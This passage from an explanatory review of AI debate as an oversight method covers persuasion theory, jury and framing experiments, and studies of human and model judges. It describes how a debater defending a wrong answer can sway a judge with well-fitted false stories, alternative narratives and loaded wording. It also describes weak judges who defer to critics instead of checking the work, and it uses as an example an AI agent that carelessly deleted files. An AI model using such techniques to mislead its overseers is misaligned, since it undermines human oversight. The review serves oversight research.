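Stating the truth does little to protect the investor here, because the true model's fit is only 1.7 per cent and a false model can easily fit better. Someone who cares only that the investor ends up with the right beliefs can protect them more effectively with a false explanation that leads to exactly the same beliefs as the true model but fits 29 times as well. This leaves the optimist far less room to offer an explanation that fits better still. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a climate scientist who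 feels obliged to say that some temperature variation is probably noise may be at the same disadvantage as someone who states the true model.

When one persuader gains from a higher estimate and another from a lower one, the only equilibrium belief is the prior. In equilibrium, no persuader can do better by changing only their own story. Suppose the investor's forecast ended up above the prior of 50 per cent. The pessimist could then say that the entrepreneur's record was bound to happen however good the entrepreneur was. That story gives the record a probability of 1, which no rival story can beat, and implies that the investor can learn nothing about the entrepreneur from it. The optimist can use the same story against any forecast below 50 per cent.

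Adding persuaders does not restore the influence of the evidence. If the prior is the only equilibrium belief, it remains the only one no matter how many persuaders join, and where the correct belief is an equilibrium, an extra persuader can stop it from being one.

In this example, having an opponent still helps the investor. The optimist alone could push the forecast 42 points above the correct figure, while the two rivals leave it seven points below. But the error from discarding the evidence grows as the evidence gets stronger. If the entrepreneur had succeeded ten times out of ten, the correct forecast would be 92 per cent, and the rivals would still bring the investor back to 50.

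The damage is smaller when the receiver rejects some stories outright. In an example with a restricted set of models, competition pulls beliefs only part of the way back to the prior. Facts with a settled meaning also continue to influence beliefs. In a trial, a juror might treat the meaning of blood on the defendant's hands as settled and a weak alibi as open to interpretation. After hearing competing lawyers, the juror would then reach the verdict that the blood and the juror's earlier beliefs support, as if nobody had mentioned the alibi.

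### Stories that people hope are true

A story can be attractive for reasons other than fit. In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) represent a narrative as a causal diagram that connects a policy to an outcome, often through other variables. People in the model use long-run correlations to work out what the diagram predicts. The correlations are real, but the diagram may be wrong about what causes them.

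Suppose employment has tended to be high when imports were low because a third factor affected both. A politician could claim that tariffs reduce imports and that lower imports create jobs. Historical data would show the correlation between imports and jobs even if tariffs did nothing for employment. The two accounts of the deleted files also attributed the same events to different causes, though both of those causes were real.

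Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people adopt the combination of narrative and policy that promises the best future. Several combinations can coexist in equilibrium if they are equally hopeful, a result Eliaz and Spiegler link to political polarisation. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, by contrast, opposed persuaders return the receiver to the prior belief. Eliaz and Spiegler's later paper *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2026) finds that when a monopoly news provider wants to keep its audience engaged, its best strategy combines false narratives and biased information, which reinforce each other.

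Fit seems to better describe a judge who has no stake in the answer and only wants to be right. A judge who wants one answer to be true could be vulnerable to both kinds of story.

### A laboratory test

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the fit rule on people recruited online. Each "investor" saw ten years of successes and failures for a fictional company and estimated its current chance of success. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success had stayed constant under each of the two. An "adviser" sent the investor a story giving the year of the change and the chance of success under each chief executive.

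Investors earned more for accurate estimates of the current chance. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

In one version, the advisers knew the true process. In another, they had only the record that the investors could see. Each version had 360 participants, and investors' estimates moved towards the adviser's target in both. The second version is the better test of interpretation, because investors knew that the adviser had no extra information and still followed the adviser's story.

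The participants in the second version then played five rounds in which investors chose between a story from a person and one from a computer program, without knowing which was which. In the first round, the program gave the complete true process, yet investors chose the person's story 49 per cent of the time, almost as often as the program's. Some of the human stories may have been close to the truth, since a third of the human advisers had reason to help.

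In the remaining rounds, the program always gave the correct current chance of success but varied the other details of its story. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's story when the program fitted those details to the record than when it picked them at random. They therefore chose the correct claim more often when it came with a well-fitted explanation, even a false one. Human advisers who faced a well-fitted story made their own stories fit better and slanted their forecasts less.

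But people did not follow the fit rule strictly. Barron and Fries estimated that an improvement of 0.1 on their 0-to-1 scale of fit raised a story's chance of adoption by only 3.2 points. They never paired an adviser who wanted a high estimate with one who wanted a low estimate, so the experiment does not test whether opposed persuaders cancel out the evidence.

Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors, each with 180 participants. They revealed the adviser's incentives, asked investors for their own explanation before showing them the adviser's, or hid the company's record from the adviser. Without these measures, investors whose advisers wanted a high or low estimate missed the true figure by 15.3 points on average, and none of the measures significantly reduced that error. Revealing incentives helped against advisers who lied, but about 30 per cent of the stories from advisers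 with a conflict of interest were true, and investors seem to have distrusted those as well.

### When competition protects the decision-maker

Verifiable disclosure protects the decision-maker when the dispute is about a missing fact. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, too, enough evidence with a settled meaning will discredit any false story. But with enough evidence that is open to interpretation, a persuader can induce any belief that the settled facts do not rule out. Asking both sides for more facts is therefore useful only if the decision-maker knows how to interpret them.

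A receiver can also penalise stories fitted to the data. The entrepreneur could have changed after any of the first four companies. A receiver who gives each date equal weight will find that a change made the record 2.3 times as probable as no change did, instead of five times. If the receiver also believes that only one entrepreneur in ten changes like this, the probability of a change is about 20 per cent, and the receiver rejects the persuader's story.

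Simply demanding a better fit from anyone with a conflict of interest works less well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that it tends to make the receiver less responsive to all data and still leaves room for misleading stories. Making persuaders commit to interpretations before they know the data does not fully solve the problem either. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who does not know what the receiver will observe but can supply several interpretations in advance. The interpretation that fits what the receiver observes can still mislead them.

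Equal skill matters because the rivals' stories cancel out only if each side can find the best reply. An honest advocate, however clever, gives up some of that ability by insisting on the true explanation. In the table, this lets the optimist reach 99 per cent instead of 76. Speaking order can also give one of two equally skilled rivals an advantage. In one version of the jury model, the prosecutor speaks first and the juror absorbs the prosecution's story before hearing the defence. The juror may then convict even after initially leaning towards acquittal, and no reinterpretation by the defence can reverse the verdict.

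## Evidence from courtrooms and political campaigns

Barron and Fries did not test whether opposed advocates cancel each other out, but some older experiments on mock jurors and voters come closer to doing so. Participants heard both sides of a case or an issue, and the experimenters changed only how each side presented it.

### One verb and the speed of a car

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students estimated how fast the cars had been going. Nine students read a question about the speed when the cars "hit" each other, and the others read the same question with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". Average estimates ranged from 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed", with "hit" at 34.0.

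The cars' real speed affected the estimates much less than the verb did. The students' average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a staged crash at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40. They had little idea how fast the cars were going, so the verb could easily influence them.

Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations. The verb might push an unsure witness towards a higher number, or it might change what the witness remembers. To test this, they showed another 150 students a film of a crash. Fifty then answered a speed question containing "smashed", 50 answered one containing "hit", and 50 answered no speed question. A week later, all 150 said whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those who had answered no speed question. Even among students who had given similar speed estimates,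 those who had read "smashed" were more likely to report glass. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what the question implied, and later cannot tell the two apart.

These samples are small, so the 18-point gap between "smashed" and "hit" is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 2 to 34 points. If loaded wording distorts memory, a judge in a debate has a good defence in rereading the source, but if it tips an uncertain judgement, rereading helps only when the source settles the point. The log of the deleted files, for example, would not show whether the agent was careless.

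### Evidence told as a story

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argue that jurors use the evidence and their own knowledge of how people behave to build a story of what happened, rather than weighing each piece of evidence separately and adding up the results. Jurors then look for the verdict that best matches the story. For example, a juror may have to decide whether "pinned against a wall" in the story counts as "unable to escape" in the law of self-defence.

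Hastie and Pennington (1996) argue in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that a juror's confidence in a story depends on its coverage, coherence and uniqueness. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. A story is coherent if it is consistent and plausible and has no missing parts, such as a motive. It is unique if no other story is also coherent. Coverage resembles the "fit" in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, but their receiver, unlike a juror, has no sense of which stories are plausible.

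In earlier interviews, Pennington and Hastie had found that jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories. But the jurors might have chosen a verdict first and then built a story to justify it. To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie made each side's story easier or harder to build. They had 130 students listen to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in "story order", which followed the events as they happened, or in "witness order", which followed the original testimony. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

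| Share of mock jurors who convicted | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When both sides used the same kind of order, the conviction rate was about 60 per cent. With the same evidence, the rate rose to 78 per cent when only the prosecution used story order and fell to 31 per cent when only the defence did. Each group had only about 32 students, so each percentage could be off by roughly 15 points.

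The toy model of slant in the section on the mathematics of debate assumed that the two sides' slants add and subtract on the log-odds scale. Pennington and Hastie's results fit that assumption well. Story order shifted the log-odds by about 1 unit in favour of whichever side used it, almost three times the slant of 0.35 in the toy model. The experiment had no known right answer, so the rates of 59 and 63 per cent show only that neither side gained much advantage from the order of its evidence, not that equal slant made the verdicts accurate.

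A side can also benefit from offering a second story. In the 1995 murder trial of O.J. Simpson, the prosecution told one detailed, chronological story. The defence offered several: professional killers had committed the murders, the police had rushed to judgement and planted blood, and careless investigators had contaminated the samples. In the story model, each coherent alternative reduces a juror's confidence in the prosecution's account. Hastie and Pennington add that the prosecution's early commitment to a detailed account of the investigation helped the defence by letting it point out many small inconsistencies. They describe their analysis of the trial as speculative.

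Offering a second story works especially well in a criminal court because reasonable doubt leads to an acquittal. An AI debate has no such default, but a debater defending a wrong answer could still use a second story to make a clear case close enough for a little slant to change the verdict.

In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of the sources and how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. If judges of AI debates do the same, a verified quotation may count for less than a smooth account that only loosely follows from it. However, Hastie and Pennington studied mostly ordinary criminal cases and did not test cases that provoke strong emotion or prejudice. They also observed four trial judges, who built stories as jurors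 did but spent more time on credibility and the strength of inferences.

The order in which the sides speak may also matter, but its effect is less predictable. Earlier researchers had claimed that whoever speaks last in a criminal trial has an advantage. D. C. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, followed the structure of a criminal trial more closely and found that early evidence had more influence. Nancy Pennington and Hastie always put the prosecution first, so their experiment did not test the effect of speaking order.

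### Telling jurors to disregard what they heard

A debater who faces loaded wording can object and ask the judge to ignore it. Courts use a similar remedy when jurors hear inadmissible evidence, such as an old conviction that the rules exclude. The judge tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not eliminate the effect.

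Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, use the meta-analysis as a human baseline for tests of AI models. They put the effect that remains after the instruction at 0.30 to 0.45 on the Cohen's h scale. In a case that would otherwise split jurors evenly, an effect of that size would raise the conviction rate from 50 per cent to between 65 and 72 per cent.

Excluded evidence is factual content, so these studies do not test framing directly. A juror who ignores the instruction may believe that the evidence is true and relevant. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), more mock jurors convicted when the judge excluded a wiretap recording because the police had obtained it illegally than when the judge excluded it as unreliable. Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason. This is mildly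 encouraging for debate, because a debater can explain why a phrase such as "wiped out" is misleading instead of only asking the judge to ignore it.

Objecting carries a risk, however. Steblay and colleagues found that when a lawyer contested evidence and the judge allowed it, the dispute made the evidence more prominent, and the evidence significantly affected verdicts. In a debate, an unsuccessful objection to "wiped out" might likewise draw the judge's attention to the phrase.

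Sandberg and colleagues failed to replicate the effect of inadmissible evidence on verdicts. They gave 624 online participants a written account of a fatal shooting in a bar, and some versions mentioned the defendant's old conviction. Mentioning the conviction did not significantly increase guilty verdicts, even when nobody objected to it. The experiment therefore shows little about whether telling jurors to disregard such evidence works, because there was no clear effect for the instruction to remove.

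The researchers also tested a package of four measures. The defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning the conviction, and the judge explained why it was inadmissible. The jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and wrote advice to help future jurors do so. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high under the standard instruction alone as with the package. But that difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which can detect an effect in just the predicted direction. A test across all four groups found no significant differences.

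### Professional judges

Expertise and experience may not protect a judge from framing. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles that each suggest an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69 per cent of the judges answered ten. Those judges estimated on average that 91 per cent of their colleagues would get the question right, while the judges who answered correctly estimated 65 per cent. The judges who chose the obvious answer also found the question easier, so a judge's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a verdict is sound.

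Irrelevant numbers influenced judges too. In one experiment, judges read about a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident and decided how much compensation to award. One group read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million at an earlier settlement conference, and the other read only that the teacher wanted a significant payment. The median award was $1 million in the first group and $700,000 in the second, and the average award was $2.21 million in the first and $808,000 in the second.

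Another experiment used statistics that were all true. In its scenario, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers there secure one barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently secured barrel has a 90 per cent chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one has a 1 per cent chance. The judges estimated the probability that negligence had caused the accident.

Out of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 negligently, and 90 of those would fall. They would secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those would fall. Negligence would therefore account for 90 of 1,089 falls, or about 8 per cent. Only about 40 per cent of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25 per cent, and about as many chose the highest, 76 to 100 per cent. Even so, they did better than doctors, fewer than 20 per cent of whom had correctly answered a nearly identical medical problem.

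A debater arguing for negligence could mislead such a judge just by quoting the 90 per cent figure accurately. To correct the mistake, the opponent would have to get the judge to follow the calculation. Supplying missing facts would not be enough, because the judges in the experiment already had all the figures.

Guthrie and colleagues also tested hindsight. Three groups of judges read about a court ruling, and each group learned of a different outcome on appeal. The judges were then asked which outcome had been most likely in advance. Among those who read that the appeal court had upheld the ruling, 82 per cent said this had been the most likely result, compared with 28 per cent and 40 per cent in the other two groups. In the deleted-files dispute, knowing that three files are lost could make the danger seem more obvious than it was when the agent acted. That would help the debater arguing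 negligence, even if both sides described the facts fairly.

In all these experiments, judges answered written questions alone, with no advocate to point out the error. Guthrie and colleagues accept that judges take more care in court than on a questionnaire, but doubt that greater motivation would change the results much.

### Rival frames in politics

Many early framing experiments showed each participant only one side's frame. In political campaigns, people usually hear from both sides, so political scientists began to ask whether opposing frames cancel each other out.

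*The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Sniderman and Theriault, 2004) reports two survey experiments. In one, some people read that government spending on the poor would give them a chance to get ahead, some read that it might mean higher taxes, and some read both arguments. People who read only one argument moved towards the side it supported. Liberals and conservatives who read both were more likely to choose the position that matched their own values. The other experiment, on whether to allow a rally by a hate group, set free speech against the risk of violence and had a similar result.

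In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) studied equivalence frames, which describe the same outcomes in different words. The problems included ones like Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, worded in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Framing effects shrank sharply when people also saw the problem restated in the opposite terms, or discussed it with people who had seen the other wording. An opposing debater is well placed to correct this kind of slant, because anyone who sees both descriptions can work out that they mean the same thing.

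The basic disease experiment has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated it with more than 6,000 people across 36 samples. The effect was clear but only about half as large as in the original.

Emphasis frames are harder to neutralise because they concern different considerations. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested them on adults and students, using a plan to manage urban growth and a rally by an extremist group as the issues. They varied how many frames people received, how strong the frames were and which side they favoured. They had first measured strength by asking other people how persuasive each frame was. For the urban growth plan, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour, building a sense of community was a weak one, and economic cost was a strong argument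 against.

Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out, leaving opinions close to those of people who had seen no frame. But when a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinions moved towards the strong one, even if the weak one was repeated. In some cases, the weak frame pushed people further towards the other side. Chong and Druckman concluded that a frame's qualities matter more than how often people hear it, and that competition changes the influence of framing without removing it.

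"Strong" here means only that a frame is persuasive. In *Framing Theory*, a review published the same year, Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or lies. If the wrong answer in a debate has the more persuasive frame, the honest side may lose even though the judge hears both sides.

The time between opposing arguments also affects how people weigh them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented opposing frames days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the one they had heard last, because the earlier frame's effect had faded. A debate avoids much of this problem by presenting both accounts to the judge in one sitting.

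### What applies to AI debates

The story-order experiment is the closest parallel to AI debate. A third party heard two opposing accounts of one case and picked a winner, and the side with the clearer account gained votes even though its opponent was present. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in AI-written debates about mysteries with known culprits, where slanting one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. This figure is half the gap in verdicts between slanting one side and slanting the other. The effect of story order, calculated the same way, was 23.5 points. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues changed the style of the arguments, while Pennington and Hastie changed the order of the evidence.

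The political results need more careful interpretation because questions about a rally or a spending plan have no correct answer. When opposed frames cancelled out, people returned to their own values or to the opinions they would have held anyway, which may be a good outcome in a democracy. But a judge uses debate because their unaided opinion is not good enough. If the frames cancel out and the judge falls back on that opinion, the debate has added nothing. The same problem arises in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model.

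Courtroom delivery and legal rules also limit the comparison. Jurors hear testimony once, at the speaker's pace, and may have to remember it for weeks. A judge reading a debate can go back and compare a claim with its source. This should reduce memory errors but may not help with questions the source leaves open. Jurors must sometimes ignore facts they believe are true, which AI debates do not normally require. Their failure to do so is therefore weak evidence about whether a judge could discount a slanted phrase after reading why it misleads.

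In these experiments, researchers also wrote or selected both accounts and then left them fixed. Chong and Druckman had to ask a separate group which frames were persuasive, whereas an AI debater learns this from every verdict during training.

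## Experiments on whether debate makes judges more accurate

Researchers have also tested debate on questions with known answers. Two debaters argue freely, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Because the debaters choose their own wording, the results include the effects of framing but don't isolate them. In most experiments, judges do better with debate than with consultancy. Whether they do better than with no help depends largely on what they already know.

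### Debates about a hidden story

Early tests were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested judges on QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts. Judges could skim the text for 90 seconds and read an argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not make them significantly more accurate. A second experiment let each debater reply once and had the same result.

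Michael and colleagues then let judges see only the parts of the text that debaters quoted. Twelve of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. On average, they saw 3.5 per cent of the story in debates and 5.8 per cent in consultancies, so debate's advantage did not come from showing them more of it.

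When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less, repeated itself, and argued less convincingly for wrong answers than humans did. Judges were right in 87 per cent of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, compared with 60 per cent when a human did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved debates between AI models by selecting for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human and model judges were both much more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

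| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why debate helped their judges when it had not helped those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and the judges could not see the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. Later results favor the last explanation, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, and that model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

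### When nothing is hidden

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial handicap, because a person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues tested situations closer to this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In six of their nine sets of questions, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The other three came with an article that only the debaters could read. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying ability judged.

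Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. On tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four. But judges who read the article themselves did better still. On tasks without a hidden article, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's, and lowered the accuracy of both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

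Carro and colleagues also found mixed results for model judges in October 2026. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
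|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models were usually right before they read anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. A debate could add little information but could still persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That does not explain why Gemma 3 4B, which had the most to learn, lost the most accuracy. The researchers suspect that a judge this weak cannot evaluate a much stronger debater's arguments.

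### People who start with a mistaken belief

Michael and colleagues' judges began almost every debate undecided because they knew nothing about the story, but people judging real disputes often already have a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources.

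Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy, a difference of about 8 points between the two changes.

Accuracy after debate was 15.2 points higher than after consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the sceptics' gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about 7 points and raised sceptics' by 5. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. The opponent in a debate helped mainly by stopping an adviser from talking judges out of correct answers.

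Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. Roughly half the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic. In one experiment, about 90 people each judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. In another, a similar number each judged a debate alone but then answered a question about a related subtopic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

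However, the first debate group started unusually low, and people who simply guessed again would on average have moved back towards 50 per cent. The final gap between debate and consultancy was about 9 points, and a rough calculation puts the margin of error at 15 points either way. Participants in a separate jury experiment also read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent. This change was in the same direction but was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

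### How hard consultancy is to beat

In most of these experiments, the consultant is wrong half the time, so trusting it completely is no better than guessing. Real AI systems are often right much more than half the time, which makes trusting them a better strategy.

Rahman and colleagues' figures give a sense of how much this matters. Their judges were right in 84 per cent of consultancies when the consultant defended the truth, and in 37 per cent when it did not. If q is the share of consultants who defend the truth, then

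accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

With q at 0.5, this gives the observed 60 per cent. At 0.7 it gives 70 per cent, the same as debate, and at 0.9 it gives 79 per cent. This assumes that judges would respond to each argument as they did in the experiment. An adviser that was right nine times in ten would leave judges more accurate than debate did, but they would still accept most of its wrong answers.

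Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of adviser with model judges. In their open consultancies, the adviser picked the correct answer on 84 per cent of the text questions with no hidden article. Judges found it as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the correct ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate than in open consultancy, and often less accurate.

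Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found a similar pattern with human judges. They gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a chatbot that answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each answer. This group answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly and the other group 69 per cent, both below the chatbot's score. In an exploratory analysis, the opposing arguments did make people more accurate on questions the chatbot got wrong.

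In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read an AI model's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief. They warn that judges might show the same bias in any oversight protocol if they know, or can guess, which answer the AI system prefers. Most debate experiments avoid the problem by assigning the answers at random.

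Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. In the original data, people who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn did worse on factual questions. Many participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. The explanation is less likely to apply to the debates about hidden stories, because the stories were fictional and the judges had not read them.

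In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. They add that their own null results come from two very simple protocols and are weak evidence about more elaborate ones.

### Judges that check and judges that defer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its baseline. One model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, then states whether it agrees and why. A weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The problems have known solutions or automated tests, so the experimenters can check every verdict.

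Adding the critic raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, according to figures in the discussion of a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In the other two pairings, accuracy rose by about 1 point, which was not significant. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. All of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

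In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge worked through the problem instead of simply trusting the critic. Neither condition held in the other two. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the results don't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

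The June follow-up added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight pairings. It also cast doubt on how much the successful judges were checking. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, had a recall (the share of relevant cases a judge identifies) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without checking it, although critics also tend to fail on the hardest problems. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that the same judge had checked the solution in 98 per cent of its correct verdicts.

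The mathematics results also show that one-sided advocacy can make a judge less accurate. Elasky and colleagues scored judges from 0 to 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect". Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.64 when it saw only the proposed solution, 0.54 after the proposer had also defended it, and 0.69 in a full debate. gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.75 in the same conditions, so for this judge debate only reversed the loss caused by the proposer's defence.

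A reader of the post objected that the protocol was an assisted grader and not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. A critic who is free to agree has no assigned answer to defend, so it has less reason to slant its account than a debater who must win.

### What average accuracy shows about framing

An accuracy of 88 per cent shows that the wrong side's framing did not usually win, but it does not measure how many verdicts depended on framing. Suppose that in 100 debates, skilful wording makes the honest side lose ten verdicts it would have won on the facts and win ten it would have lost. Accuracy stays the same, although wording decided 20 verdicts.

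Khan and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of false claims from that of slanted descriptions of true ones when they varied what debaters could show a model judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could write arguments but not use verified quotations, and most accurate when they could show only quotations. Adding the debaters' own prose to the quotations lowered accuracy because the prose helped the wrong side more. But prose can contain both false claims and slanted descriptions, and the experiment does not show which of them lowered accuracy.

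Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict, about 24 in all, to find out what caused the errors. An error could have several causes. They blamed rhetoric and style for 8 per cent of the errors, or about two debates. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's, and in 46 per cent the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. This suggests that better use of evidence would have prevented more errors than plainer language would. But the researchers could count only the rhetoric they noticed, and some framing may work because people don't notice it.

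The choice of questions also limited how much effect framing could have. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer and called it unambiguous. The text of the story therefore determined the answer, and a good quotation could often be enough for the judge to decide. A question like whether the agent that deleted the files took reasonable care would not have qualified, since people can accept all the facts and still disagree.

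These averages also come from debaters who were not searching for a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters defended fixed, assigned statements, so the results concern average-case robustness, not robustness to the worst claims an adversary could find.

### Does persuasiveness favour the truth?

Supporters of debate argue that more persuasive debaters should make judges more accurate, because the honest side has more genuine evidence to draw on and the dishonest side has more weaknesses to hide. As both debaters become more skilled, the honest one's ability to find evidence and expose weaknesses should improve faster than the dishonest one's ability to conceal them.

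Khan and colleagues tested this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a measure of skill. They gave each debater one rating for when it defended correct answers and another for when it defended incorrect ones. If A is the first rating minus the second, then in a debate between two copies of the same model

chance that the honest side wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−A/400</sup>)

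Better rhetoric makes the judge more accurate only if it helps the honest side more than the dishonest side. A judge accuracy of 76 per cent corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for the honest side. If better rhetoric adds 100 points to both ratings, accuracy does not change. If it adds 100 points to the honest side and 50 to the dishonest side, accuracy rises to 81 per cent, and if the gains are reversed, it falls to 70 per cent.

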